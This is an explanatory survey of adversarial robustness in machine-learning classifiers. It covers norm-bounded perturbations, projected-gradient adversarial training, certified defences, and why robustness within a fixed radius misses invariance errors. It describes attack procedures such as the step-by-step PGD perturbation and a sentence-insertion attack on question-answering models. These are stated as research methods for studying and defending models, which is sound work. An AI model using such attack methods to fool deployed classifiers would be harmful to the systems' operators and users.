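# Why robustness to small perturbations is not complete adversarial robustness

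## Adversarial examples and norm-bounded defences

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker slightly changes the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph so that the classifier returns a different label, although most people could not tell the two pictures apart. Many of the defences against this attack are norm-bounded, meaning that researchers train a classifier to keep its answer whenever the input changes by less than a fixed distance, or prove that it will. Such a classifier may still be vulnerable to other adversarial examples, because a small change can alter the correct answer while the classifier keeps its old one.

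Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network change its label for an image, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how to find such changes with little computation.

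### The broad definition and its replacement

Early papers used the term "adversarial example" only for slightly altered images. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defined it more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to fool a model into an incorrect output. This definition doesn't require the change to be small, or the input to be changed at all. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow counted his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model.

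Real attackers often have no reason to make their changes subtle. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and need to get past an automatic copyright filter. They crop the video or film a television screen, which changes the picture in ways that anyone can see but that viewers do not mind.

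Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put the broad definition in symbols. Write f for the classifier and O for the oracle, the source of correct labels for every input that has one. In practice the oracle is usually a group of human judges. An adversarial example is then any input x* that an attacker has created such that

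f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

The oracle labels any image whose label people would agree on, even if the image isn't in a dataset or no camera has taken it. It puts all other images, such as static, into a "garbage class" of inputs without a label.

This definition is hard to improve on as a goal, but it is very hard to use in practice. An attack may try thousands of candidate images for a single photograph, and the definition requires a correct label for each. Having people label them is slow and expensive. Labelling them automatically would require a program that already labels everything correctly, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

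Researchers therefore replaced the oracle with a rule of thumb. They take an input x whose correct label y they already know, allow the attacker to move only a short distance from it, and assume that y remains correct throughout. Goodfellow and colleagues described this openly as swapping the human labeller for a heuristic one "that copies labels from nearby points". Under the replacement, an attack on a correctly classified x succeeds when it finds an x* with

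f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The oracle has dropped out. A computer can check both conditions without human help.

### Measuring a small change

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change as a single number. Three norms are common in this field. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed, though it is not strictly a norm in the mathematical sense. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

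If an attacker changes the brightness values of a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.0) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.0), where 0 is black and 1 is white, the changes are 0, −0.3, 0.4 and 0. Two pixels changed, so the ℓ0 size is 2. The ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.4. If the attacker had instead changed each pixel by 0.25, the ℓ2 size would still be 0.5, but the ℓ0 size would be 4 and the ℓ∞ size 0.25. Which change counts as smaller therefore depends on the norm.

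The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel, each by at most ε.

Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog and truck. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, including some that most people could not identify. The usual radii, both under ℓ∞, are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Digital images typically store brightness in steps of 1/255, so the CIFAR-10 radius lets each colour value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. The MNIST radius is roughly ten times as large.

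Goodfellow defended the choice of ℓ∞ with measurements on MNIST. Leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest two digits with different labels under ℓ2 were a 4 and a 9 at distance 2.83. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moved it an ℓ2 distance of 4.8 but left it plainly a 4. Under ℓ2, the noisy 4 was therefore further from the original than the 9 was from the 4 in the closest pair. Under ℓ∞ the order was sensible, because the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair with different labels, another 4 and 9, was 0.76 apart.

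### Robust error and adversarial training

With a norm and a radius fixed, a model's quality comes down to one number. Tramèr and colleagues write the robust error as

robust error = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. For each test input the maximum is 1 as soon as a single allowed change Δ leads to any answer other than y. Robust accuracy is one minus this error. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define it equivalently as the probability that the model classifies an input correctly and gives the same answer throughout the ball around it. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy.

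Adversarial training tries to lower the robust error directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it up as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ].

Here θ denotes the model's adjustable parameters, and L is the loss, a smooth measure of how badly the model's output fits the label y. The attacker looks for the most damaging change within the ball (the inner maximum), while the trainer chooses parameters for which even the most damaging change does little harm (the outer minimum).

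Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
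4. If a pixel has ended up more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

When ε is 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.5 can end anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The procedure took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where the radius was smaller. The trainer then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the altered image, using the original label. In Goodfellow and Papernot's illustration, an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat until the model classifies it as a vulture, and the trainer then trains the model to classify the altered picture as a cat.

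Without adversarial training, the MNIST network in the 2017 experiments correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% after a one-step version of the attack. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried on it. On CIFAR-10, their best network had about 46% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised this to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

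All these scores depend on how hard the attacker searches. The same MNIST network scored 93.2% against an attack with 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against one with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A better search might lower the score further. Several defences that looked strong failed against better attacks, often because they had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and the network still misclassified the same perturbed images.

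### What a certified defence proves

A certified defence removes this dependence on the attacker's skill because it comes with a calculation showing that no change within the ball can alter the model's answer.

One way to do the calculation is interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values that the attacker could give it and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b from two pixels, with a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and ε = 0.1. Then a lies between 0.2 and 0.4, b lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the unit's output lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If, at the last layer, the lowest possible score for "seven" exceeds the highest possible score for every other digit, the network answers "seven" for every input in the ball. The ranges usually include combinations that no real input produces, so a failed proof does not mean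 that an attack exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses interval bound propagation as the certified half of its training method. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) instead encloses every output that the ball can produce in a convex region and checks that the predicted class stays the same across all of it.

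Another way to guarantee robustness is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. For a network whose vector of scores never moves more than L times as far as the input, both measured by ℓ2, Brau and colleagues give the guaranteed radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 · L). With L = 1 and a gap of 1.4, no change to the input smaller than about 0.99 can alter the answer. Computing this radius takes one run of the network.

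Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The gap between them can be very wide. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network that kept 93.8% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at radius 0.3, but their verification program could not prove robustness for any of the first ten digits within its time limit of 1,000 seconds. A second network, trained with certification in mind, had a certified accuracy of 94.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracies in their comparison are between 36% and 40%.

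The proof shows that the answer is stable, but Brau and colleagues are explicit that it does not show that the answer is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region around that input.

### The assumption about labels

Robust error, adversarial training and certification all use the same label y for every point in the ball. This is valid only if every perturbation in the ball preserves the correct label, that is, if O(x + Δ) = O(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

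Szegedy and colleagues first stated as fact that a small perturbation cannot change the category of the object in an image. Later in the same paper, they said more cautiously that imperceptibly tiny changes do not *normally* do so. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because a camera that stores brightness in steps of 1/255 discards anything finer, a classifier should not react to differences below that precision. Their ImageNet example used a change of about that size.

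The argument is good, but it does not justify the radii now in use. A radius of eight brightness steps is eight times what the camera discards. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues justified a radius of 0.25 separately, on the grounds that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. Only tests with human readers can confirm this. Researchers are also tempted to use larger radii because a larger ball tests the model on more inputs. Goodfellow recommended making ε as large as possible while still preserving the classes.

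Some radii are too large. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey one. A tighter limit follows from Goodfellow's measurements. The midpoint of the 4 and the 9 that lay 0.76 apart differs from each of them by at most 0.38 in any pixel. At radius 0.4 the midpoint falls inside both balls, so a classifier that was correct and robust at both digits would have to label it both a 4 and a 9. At 0.3 the two balls no longer touch, but this does not show that every image inside either ball still looks like the digit at its centre.

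Robust accuracy does not reveal whether every point in a norm ball has the same true label as the ball's centre. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation can change its prediction, but its robust accuracy is still low because most of the test digits have other labels. However, robust accuracy compares every prediction within a ball with the label of the ball's centre. If a perturbation within the ball turns a 3 into a 5 and the model still answers "3", this counts as a success even though the correct answer is now "5". Jacobsen and colleagues call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example.

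## Two kinds of error: too sensitive and too invariant

A classifier is too sensitive if it answers "vulture" for a slightly altered image of a cat, and too invariant if it still answers "3" after a small change has turned the 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues define these opposite mistakes separately. Both definitions start from an input x for which the classifier's answer f(x) matches the correct label O(x), and let the attacker replace x with a new input x*.

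The new input x* is an ε-bounded sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, the same conditions that define a successful norm-bounded attack.

It is an ε-bounded invariance adversarial example if

1. f(x*) = f(x), meaning that the classifier's answer has stayed the same,
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) is not the garbage class, meaning that the correct answer is now a different class, and
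3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The conditions for a sensitivity adversarial example do not depend on the correct label of x*, so they identify the wrong inputs wherever a perturbation within ε changes that label. Suppose a perturbation smaller than ε turns a 3 into a 5, and the classifier correctly changes its answer from "3" to "5". The perturbed image counts as an adversarial example even though the classifier labels it correctly.

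Other definitions avoid this by adding the condition O(x*) = O(x), so that a sensitivity adversarial example is a changed input whose correct label is the same but whose predicted label has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues included the condition in their 2019 workshop paper, as did Chen, Ji and Evans for text in *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022). *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) meets it by restricting the attacker. The correct output depends only on how far the input lies along one direction, and the attacker may move the input only at right angles to that direction, so the correct output stays the same.

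A semantic change to an input alters the oracle's label, and a nuisance change does not. A classifier is too sensitive if a nuisance change alters its answer and too invariant if a semantic change fails to alter it, and the same classifier can have both faults.

### Where the idea and its names came from

Researchers working on language drew this contrast before anyone defined it formally. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They noted that image classifiers treat two pictures of the same thing as different, while these programs treat sentences with different meanings as the same, such as "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881".

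Their attack added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The correct answer stayed the same and the program's answer changed, so these are sensitivity adversarial examples by the definitions above. Yet Jia and Liang blamed too much invariance, because the programs did not distinguish the added sentence from one that answered the question. The definitions depend only on whether each answer changed, not on the cause.

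Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue models with edits that should not change the response and edits that should. In the same month, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, attacked image classifiers by making large changes to images. They redrew a 3 as an 8, and a classifier with 98.64% test accuracy still labeled it a 3. The term "Type I" comes from statistics. For a classifier that detects 3s, rejecting an altered 3 is a false negative, or Type II error, and accepting an 8 is a false positive, or Type I error.

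Two months later, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues gave the fault its usual name in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They divided a network's errors into sensitivity to task-irrelevant changes and invariance to task-relevant ones, and found that they could alter the content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. The 2019 workshop paper applied the idea to norm-bounded defences, but its definitions still covered hidden layers and changes of any size. Tramèr and colleagues narrowed them to the classifier's final prediction and to changes within ε.

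*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to graphs, where a classifier labels each node partly by its links to other nodes. People cannot easily inspect a large graph and tell whether a node's correct label has changed, so the paper's definitions use a reference classifier in place of the oracle.

The literature therefore has several pairs of names for much the same contrast:

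| Source | Too sensitive | Too invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | oversensitive | overly stable |
| Niu and Bansal | over-sensitive | over-stable |
| Tang and colleagues | Type II | Type I |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | perturbation-based | invariance-based |
| Tramèr and colleagues | sensitivity | invariance |
| Chen and colleagues | fickle | obstinate |
| Gosch and colleagues | adversarial | over-robust |

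"Perturbation-based" is a confusing name, since an attacker perturbs the input in both cases.

### Two classifiers that ignore too much

The constant classifier described earlier has no sensitivity adversarial examples at any radius. If it always answers "3", it gets only the 3s right, and an attacker can turn any of them into an invariance adversarial example by redrawing it as another digit. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness involves at least three quantities: accuracy, sensitivity and invariance.

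Ordinary accuracy is enough to reveal the flaw in the constant classifier, but not the flaw in another of their examples. That classifier turns each pixel of an MNIST digit white if it is brighter than 0.5 and black otherwise, then passes the image to a neural network. This barely reduces accuracy, because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. It also makes the classifier very robust under the ℓ∞ norm. A black pixel has to brighten by more than 0.5 before the network's input changes, so thresholding removes most smaller perturbations.

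Thresholding also removes semantic changes. Suppose an attacker turns a 1 into a 4 by dimming the upright stroke from 1 to 0.55 and drawing the missing strokes on the black background at 0.45. No pixel changes by more than 0.45, but a person sees a grey 4 whose upright is slightly brighter than the rest. After thresholding, the upright is white and the new strokes are black, as in the original image. The network therefore receives the same input for the 1 and the 4, and further training cannot enable it to distinguish them.

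### A blind spot on two spheres

In these two examples it is obvious what the classifier ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues also built a classifier that is both too sensitive and too invariant, even though it makes almost no mistakes on random test points. The task comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the classifier has to identify whether the sphere's radius is 1 or 1.3. A classifier could solve the task perfectly by checking whether the point is more than 1.15 from the centre.

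The faulty classifier leaves out ten of the 500 coordinates. It computes the length of the part it sees and compares it with a threshold b:

D(x) = sign(‖(x₁, …, x₄₉₀)‖₂ − b),

where −1 means "inner" and +1 means "outer". The threshold lies halfway between the longest seen part of any inner training point and the shortest seen part of any outer one. With about a thousand training points, b comes to roughly 1.13.

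On average, a random point's squared length is spread evenly over its coordinates, so the ten unseen ones hold 10/500, or 2%, of it. A typical inner point therefore has a seen part of length √0.98 ≈ 0.99 and an unseen part of length √0.02 ≈ 0.14. The invariance attack takes three steps:

1. Leave the 490 seen coordinates alone, so that the classifier's answer cannot change.
2. Work out how long the unseen part must be for the point to lie on the outer sphere. The total squared length there is 1.3² = 1.69. The seen part supplies 0.98 of this and leaves 0.71 for the unseen part, whose length must be √0.71 ≈ 0.84.
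3. Multiply the ten unseen coordinates by about 6, which lengthens the unseen part from 0.14 to 0.84.

The point is now on the outer sphere, and the classifier still answers "inner".

The sensitivity attack starts from a typical outer point, with a seen part of length 1.29 and an unseen part of length 0.18. The attacker shrinks the seen part to 1.12, just below the threshold, and lengthens the unseen part to √(1.69 − 1.12²) = 0.66 to keep the point on the outer sphere. The correct label is still "outer", but the classifier now outputs "inner".

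| Point | Seen part | Unseen part | Whole length | Classifier's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inner point | 0.990 | 0.141 | 1.000 | inner | inner |
| After the invariance attack | 0.990 | 0.843 | 1.300 | inner | outer |
| Typical outer point | 1.287 | 0.184 | 1.300 | outer | outer |
| After the sensitivity attack | 1.120 | 0.660 | 1.300 | inner | outer |

The invariance attack moves its point by about 0.70 and the sensitivity attack by about 0.50.

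Sensitivity attacks fail on the inner sphere because the seen part of a point cannot be longer than the whole point, which has length 1, so no movement along the sphere can bring it to 1.13. Invariance attacks fail on correctly classified outer points, whose seen part is longer than 1.13. As long as the classifier's answer remains "outer", such a point is too long to fit on the inner sphere. A researcher who ran only sensitivity attacks along the spheres, on a test set of mostly inner points, would conclude that the classifier was almost perfectly robust.

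Jacobsen and colleagues built the blind spot in by hand, but Tang and colleagues had earlier trained a network that had one. Their network classified points from two spheres, of radius 0.8 and 1, in 100 dimensions. It had 90 hidden units, so at least ten directions could not affect its answer. After training on 64 million points, it misclassified fewer than one random point in 10,000, and its answer stayed the same when they moved points from the inner sphere outwards along the missing directions. Their formula sets the squared length of a point's component along those directions to 0.36, which moves a typical point to a radius of about 0.97, slightly short of the outer sphere. To reach the outer sphere, the squared length would need to be about 0.42. Tang and colleagues also reported that sensitivity adversarial examples were hard to find for this network, but the outer-sphere attack described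 above suggests that such examples exist.

### Are they the same error?

Both attacks on the spheres end at an outer point that the classifier labels "inner", so there may be only one error, with two names for where the attacker started. Tang and colleagues consider this objection. An 8 that a classifier labels as a 3 could be a 3 that was redrawn as an 8, or an 8 that was slightly altered.

The objection is right if there is no limit on distance. Let x* be any input with a correct label that the classifier gets wrong, such as an 8 that it classifies as a 3.

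- Compared with an 8 that the classifier gets right, the correct label is the same and the prediction has changed from "8" to "3". This makes x* a sensitivity adversarial example.
- Compared with a 3 that the classifier gets right, the prediction is the same and the correct label has changed from 3 to 8. This makes x* an invariance adversarial example.

The classifier therefore needs to get only one 3 or one 8 right for x* to count as an adversarial example of at least one kind. Conversely, every adversarial example of either kind is an input that the classifier gets wrong. Without a limit on distance, the two kinds together cover every error on inputs that have a correct label, as long as the classifier gets at least one reference point right in either the correct class or the predicted class. Relative to a correctly classified 5, x* is an adversarial example of neither kind, because both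 the correct label and the prediction have changed.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that allowing unlimited changes also makes invariance attacks trivial. To attack an 8, an attacker could submit any unaltered digit that the classifier misreads as an 8. This is one reason they bounded the changes.

Once perturbations are bounded by ε, the starting point matters, because it must lie within ε of x* and be a point that the data could plausibly contain. The invariance attack on the spheres produces a point that is 0.70 from a typical inner point but at least 0.72 from every typical outer point. At ε = 0.71, an attacker who starts from typical points can reach it only from the inner sphere, so only a test for invariance finds the error. Some outer points that the classifier gets right are only about 0.24 away, but their unseen parts are more than three times the typical length, so a random test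 set would practically never include one.

Gosch and colleagues describe the general case, in which the classifier's boundary between two classes, blue and red, lies partly inside the true red region. The strip between the true boundary and the classifier's boundary contains red inputs that the classifier labels blue. Balls around blue test points enter the strip across the true boundary, and balls around red test points enter it across the classifier's boundary. If the strip is wide, each set of balls covers only its own side. If red inputs are rare near the strip, there may be no red test points close enough to reveal the error. Adversarial training can even reinforce the error by labeling red inputs inside the blue points' balls as "blue".

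The two errors can also have separate causes. In a three-feature example from Tang and colleagues, the oracle uses features 1 and 2, while the classifier uses features 1 and 3 and still gets every training point right. Because the classifier relies on feature 3, changing that feature can alter its prediction even though the correct label stays the same. It also ignores feature 2, so its prediction stays the same even when a change to that feature alters the correct label. Training the classifier to ignore feature 3 would not make it use feature 2.

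Jacobsen and colleagues make a similar point about linear classifiers. Sensitivity depends on the direction that the classifier stretches most, and invariance depends on the directions that it stretches least or removes. A classifier that multiplies one coordinate by 100 and another by 0 is extremely sensitive to the first and completely invariant to the second. Reducing the 100 makes it less sensitive to the first coordinate but doesn't change its invariance to the second.

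If every change within ε preserves the correct label, the two kinds of error are separated by distance, because invariance adversarial examples can occur only beyond ε. If some changes within ε alter the correct label, both kinds of error can occur within ε.

### Inputs with no correct label

Neither kind of adversarial example includes images with no correct label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) created images that people could not recognise as anything but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, including a picture of static that one network labelled a lion.

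Such an image meets the broad definition of an adversarial example, because the classifier assigns it a class and the oracle does not. But if an attacker turns a photograph of a lion into static, the correct label neither stays the same nor changes to another class. The definition of an invariance adversarial example explicitly excludes this case.

The exclusion makes sense for a classifier that has to choose one of ten digits. No digit is a correct label for static, so an attacker could defeat any such classifier by erasing the digit. A classifier that could also answer "none of these" would have a correct answer for these images, so a full test of its robustness would have to include them.

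## Why no perturbation radius prevents both errors

Whether a norm ball contains a semantic change depends on how close its centre is to an input that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues write this distance as ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor the garbage class },

where y is the correct label of x.

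A defender who knew ε*(x) could exclude every semantic change by keeping the radius below it. But many nuisance changes are larger than ε*(x), so robustness within that radius does not protect against them. A radius large enough to include them also includes semantic changes.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that each input is a pair of numbers, and the oracle labels it "positive" if the first number is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. An attacker starts from x = (0.2, 0).

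| Change | New input | Size of change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0) | 0 | positive |
| Lower the first number by 0.3 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 | negative |
| Raise the second number by 5 | (0.2, 5) | 5 | positive |

The sizes are the same under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because each change affects only one number. Under ℓ0 both changes have size 1, so no ℓ0 radius separates them either. The smallest change that alters the label lowers the first number by 0.2, so ε*(x) = 0.2.

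To keep a classifier's output the same under the change of 5, a defender needs a radius of at least 5. A ball that large also contains (−0.1, 0), so a classifier that gives one output throughout the ball wrongly labels that point "positive".

A radius of 0.1 allows the classifier to answer correctly at (−0.1, 0), but also allows it to answer wrongly at (0.2, 5). A classifier could ignore the first number and answer "positive" whenever the second is below 1. It would be correct at x and give the same answer throughout the small ball, but it would get both altered inputs wrong.

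### The general argument

A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that does not. In symbols, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Distance-oracle misalignment occurs when this condition fails, meaning that some input with a different label from x is at least as close to x as some input with the same label. In the example, (−0.1, 0) has a different label and is 0.3 away from x, while (0.2, 5) has the same label and is 5 away.

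Take an input x at which this happens, and a classifier that labels x correctly as y. Let x₂ be the nearest input that belongs to another class, so that its distance from x is ε*(x). Let x₁ be an input with label y that is at least as far away. A defender who makes the classifier constant in a ball of radius ε around x has two options:

- **ε is at least ε*(x).** The ball contains x₂, so the classifier answers y there. The correct label of x₂ is different, which makes x₂ an invariance adversarial example.
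- **ε is less than ε*(x).** The ball contains neither x₂ nor x₁. Robustness no longer forces an error at x₂, but it places no limit on the answer at x₁. If that answer is not y, then x₁ is a sensitivity adversarial example for an attacker who may move as far as x₁.

Tramèr and colleagues put a radius of exactly ε*(x) in the second case, but a ball that includes its own edge already contains x₂.

If a certified defence covers a radius of ε*(x) or more around a correctly classified input, its certificate also proves that the classifier is wrong at x₂. A smaller radius leaves errors possible but does not force them, since a classifier identical to the oracle is robust at every radius below ε*(x) and makes no errors. The argument therefore limits what robustness within a ball can guarantee, but it does not show that every classifier must make one of the two errors.

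### The same distance, with and without a new object

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate misalignment with two ImageNet photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change of size 22. They then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to each original photograph. The noise is barely visible, and the goldfinch and the crab are still easy to recognize.

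The ℓ2 norm does not depend on where in the picture the changes are. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel from 0 to 1, a change of size 19 spread evenly alters each value by only about 0.05. Replacing the bird with a pineapple concentrates a change of the same size in one part of the picture. A radius of 19 therefore requires the classifier to ignore the pineapple, while a smaller radius excludes the evenly spread noise. The same problem arises in any collection of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

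### Robust error can penalise the correct classifier

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the usual robust error the "constant in the ball" measure and contrast it with an "exact in the ball" measure, which compares each answer with the correct label at the same point:

constant in the ball: the probability that some z in the ball around x has f(z) ≠ O(x)

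exact in the ball: the probability that some z in the ball around x has f(z) ≠ O(z)

A classifier identical to the oracle always has an exact-in-the-ball error of zero, but its error under the usual constant-in-the-ball measure can be as high as 100%. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with parity, where an input is a string of bits and its label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so at a radius of one flip, every input counts as a constant-in-the-ball error even though the classifier is perfect.

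Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give an even simpler case. Two inputs are equally likely, have different labels and are closer together than the perturbation radius. A classifier that gets both right has a robust error of 100%, because the ball of that radius around each input contains the other. A constant classifier has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible, so choosing between the two classifiers by robust error favors the one that is wrong half the time.

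According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), when the radius is large enough for the ball to cover the whole input space, a constant function has the lowest constant-in-the-ball error, while the true labelling still has the lowest exact-in-the-ball error. The exact measure states the goal better, but it again requires an oracle.

### Building an aligned distance

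The problem affects any distance that does not perfectly capture meaning, not just the ℓp norms, as Jacobsen and colleagues noted in 2019. A distance aligned with the oracle might remove it, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. Their proof shows how to construct each from the other.

Given an aligned distance, a classifier could store one correctly labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example. If the new input is a handwritten 3, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the stored 3 than to any other stored digit, so the label is correct. Ten labelled images would therefore be enough to classify every possible handwritten digit without error.

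**From a classifier to a distance.** Suppose that someone has a classifier f that always agrees with the oracle. Define

dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise.

The distance is aligned because it is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels.

A defender can't use the second construction in practice because it requires a perfect classifier, but it shows what robustness would mean under an aligned distance. A ball of radius 0.5 around one image of a 3 would contain every possible 3 and nothing else, so a classifier that was correct on that image and robust within the ball would be correct on all 3s.

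### How much the lemma rules out

Alignment requires the two most dissimilar 4s anyone could draw to be closer together than any 4 is to any 9. The ℓ∞ norm fails this requirement on MNIST, because two 4s whose strokes fall on different pixels can be 1.0 apart, while Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 only 0.76 apart. Any norm fails when the distance between two classes is smaller than the width of either class.

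A distance can fail the test and still be good enough. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, those from 0 to 10 belong to class A, those from 11 to 21 belong to class B, and no other number has a label. The distance is misaligned because 0 and 10 share a label but are further apart than 10 and 11, which have different labels. Yet a classifier that switches from A to B at 10.5 makes no errors, and its answer doesn't change within 0.4 of any labelled number.

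The two-case argument considers one ball at a time. In this example, the balls around all the numbers from 0 to 10 together cover class A, although no single ball does. Covering a class of images this way would require training images close to everything that people could recognise as a member. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that adversarial training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently. It also proves a trade-off between robustness under different norms, so a defender who switches to another norm loses some robustness under the first.

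The phrase "as hard as" could also mislead, because in computer science it usually describes how many steps or examples a problem requires. The lemma doesn't address either. It shows only that a solution to one problem yields a solution to the other, so when the classification task is easy, finding a perfectly aligned distance is easy too. In the two-number example, one such distance is 0 between inputs whose first numbers have the same sign and 1 between all others.

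Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust learning is computationally hard if some ordinary learning problems are. They also study rules that output "yes" when every bit on a fixed list is 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random from strings of n bits. A learner needs only polynomially many examples to learn such a rule robustly if the attacker may flip a number of bits proportional to log n, but no polynomial number is enough if the number of flips grows faster than log n. These results use the exact-in-the-ball measure, so they do not depend on mistaken labels inside the ball.

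The lemma also applies only to perfect distances. A defender might accept an imperfect distance that handles the changes attackers are likely to make, and researchers have tried to learn such distances from human judgements of similarity.

### A separate radius for each input

The invariance error in the two-case argument arises because the radius is too large for a particular input. Giving each input its own radius is an obvious remedy. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) motivates this with a dataset in which some points lie close to the other class and others far from it. If all points share one radius, a large one makes the balls around the close points overlap, which reduces accuracy, while a small one gives the distant points less protection than they could have had.

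Chowdhury and Urner propose giving each training point a radius of at most half its distance to the nearest point with a different label, so that balls with different labels never overlap. Their example has two pairs of points with different labels: (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), which are 0.2 apart, and (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), which are 1.1 apart. A uniform radius cannot exceed 0.1, but their rule allows the right-hand points a radius of 0.55.

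If the defender knew ε*(x) for every input, using a separate radius for each input would eliminate the forced invariance error. At (0.2, 0) the radius would be just under 0.2, and the ball would contain no negative inputs. It would not contain (0.2, 5) either, so the classifier could still be too sensitive there.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri replace the ball around x with a protected region that contains every point closer to x than to any point of the other class in the data distribution. They prove that a classifier can be constant on each of these regions and still be as accurate as the best possible classifier, and that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions everywhere.

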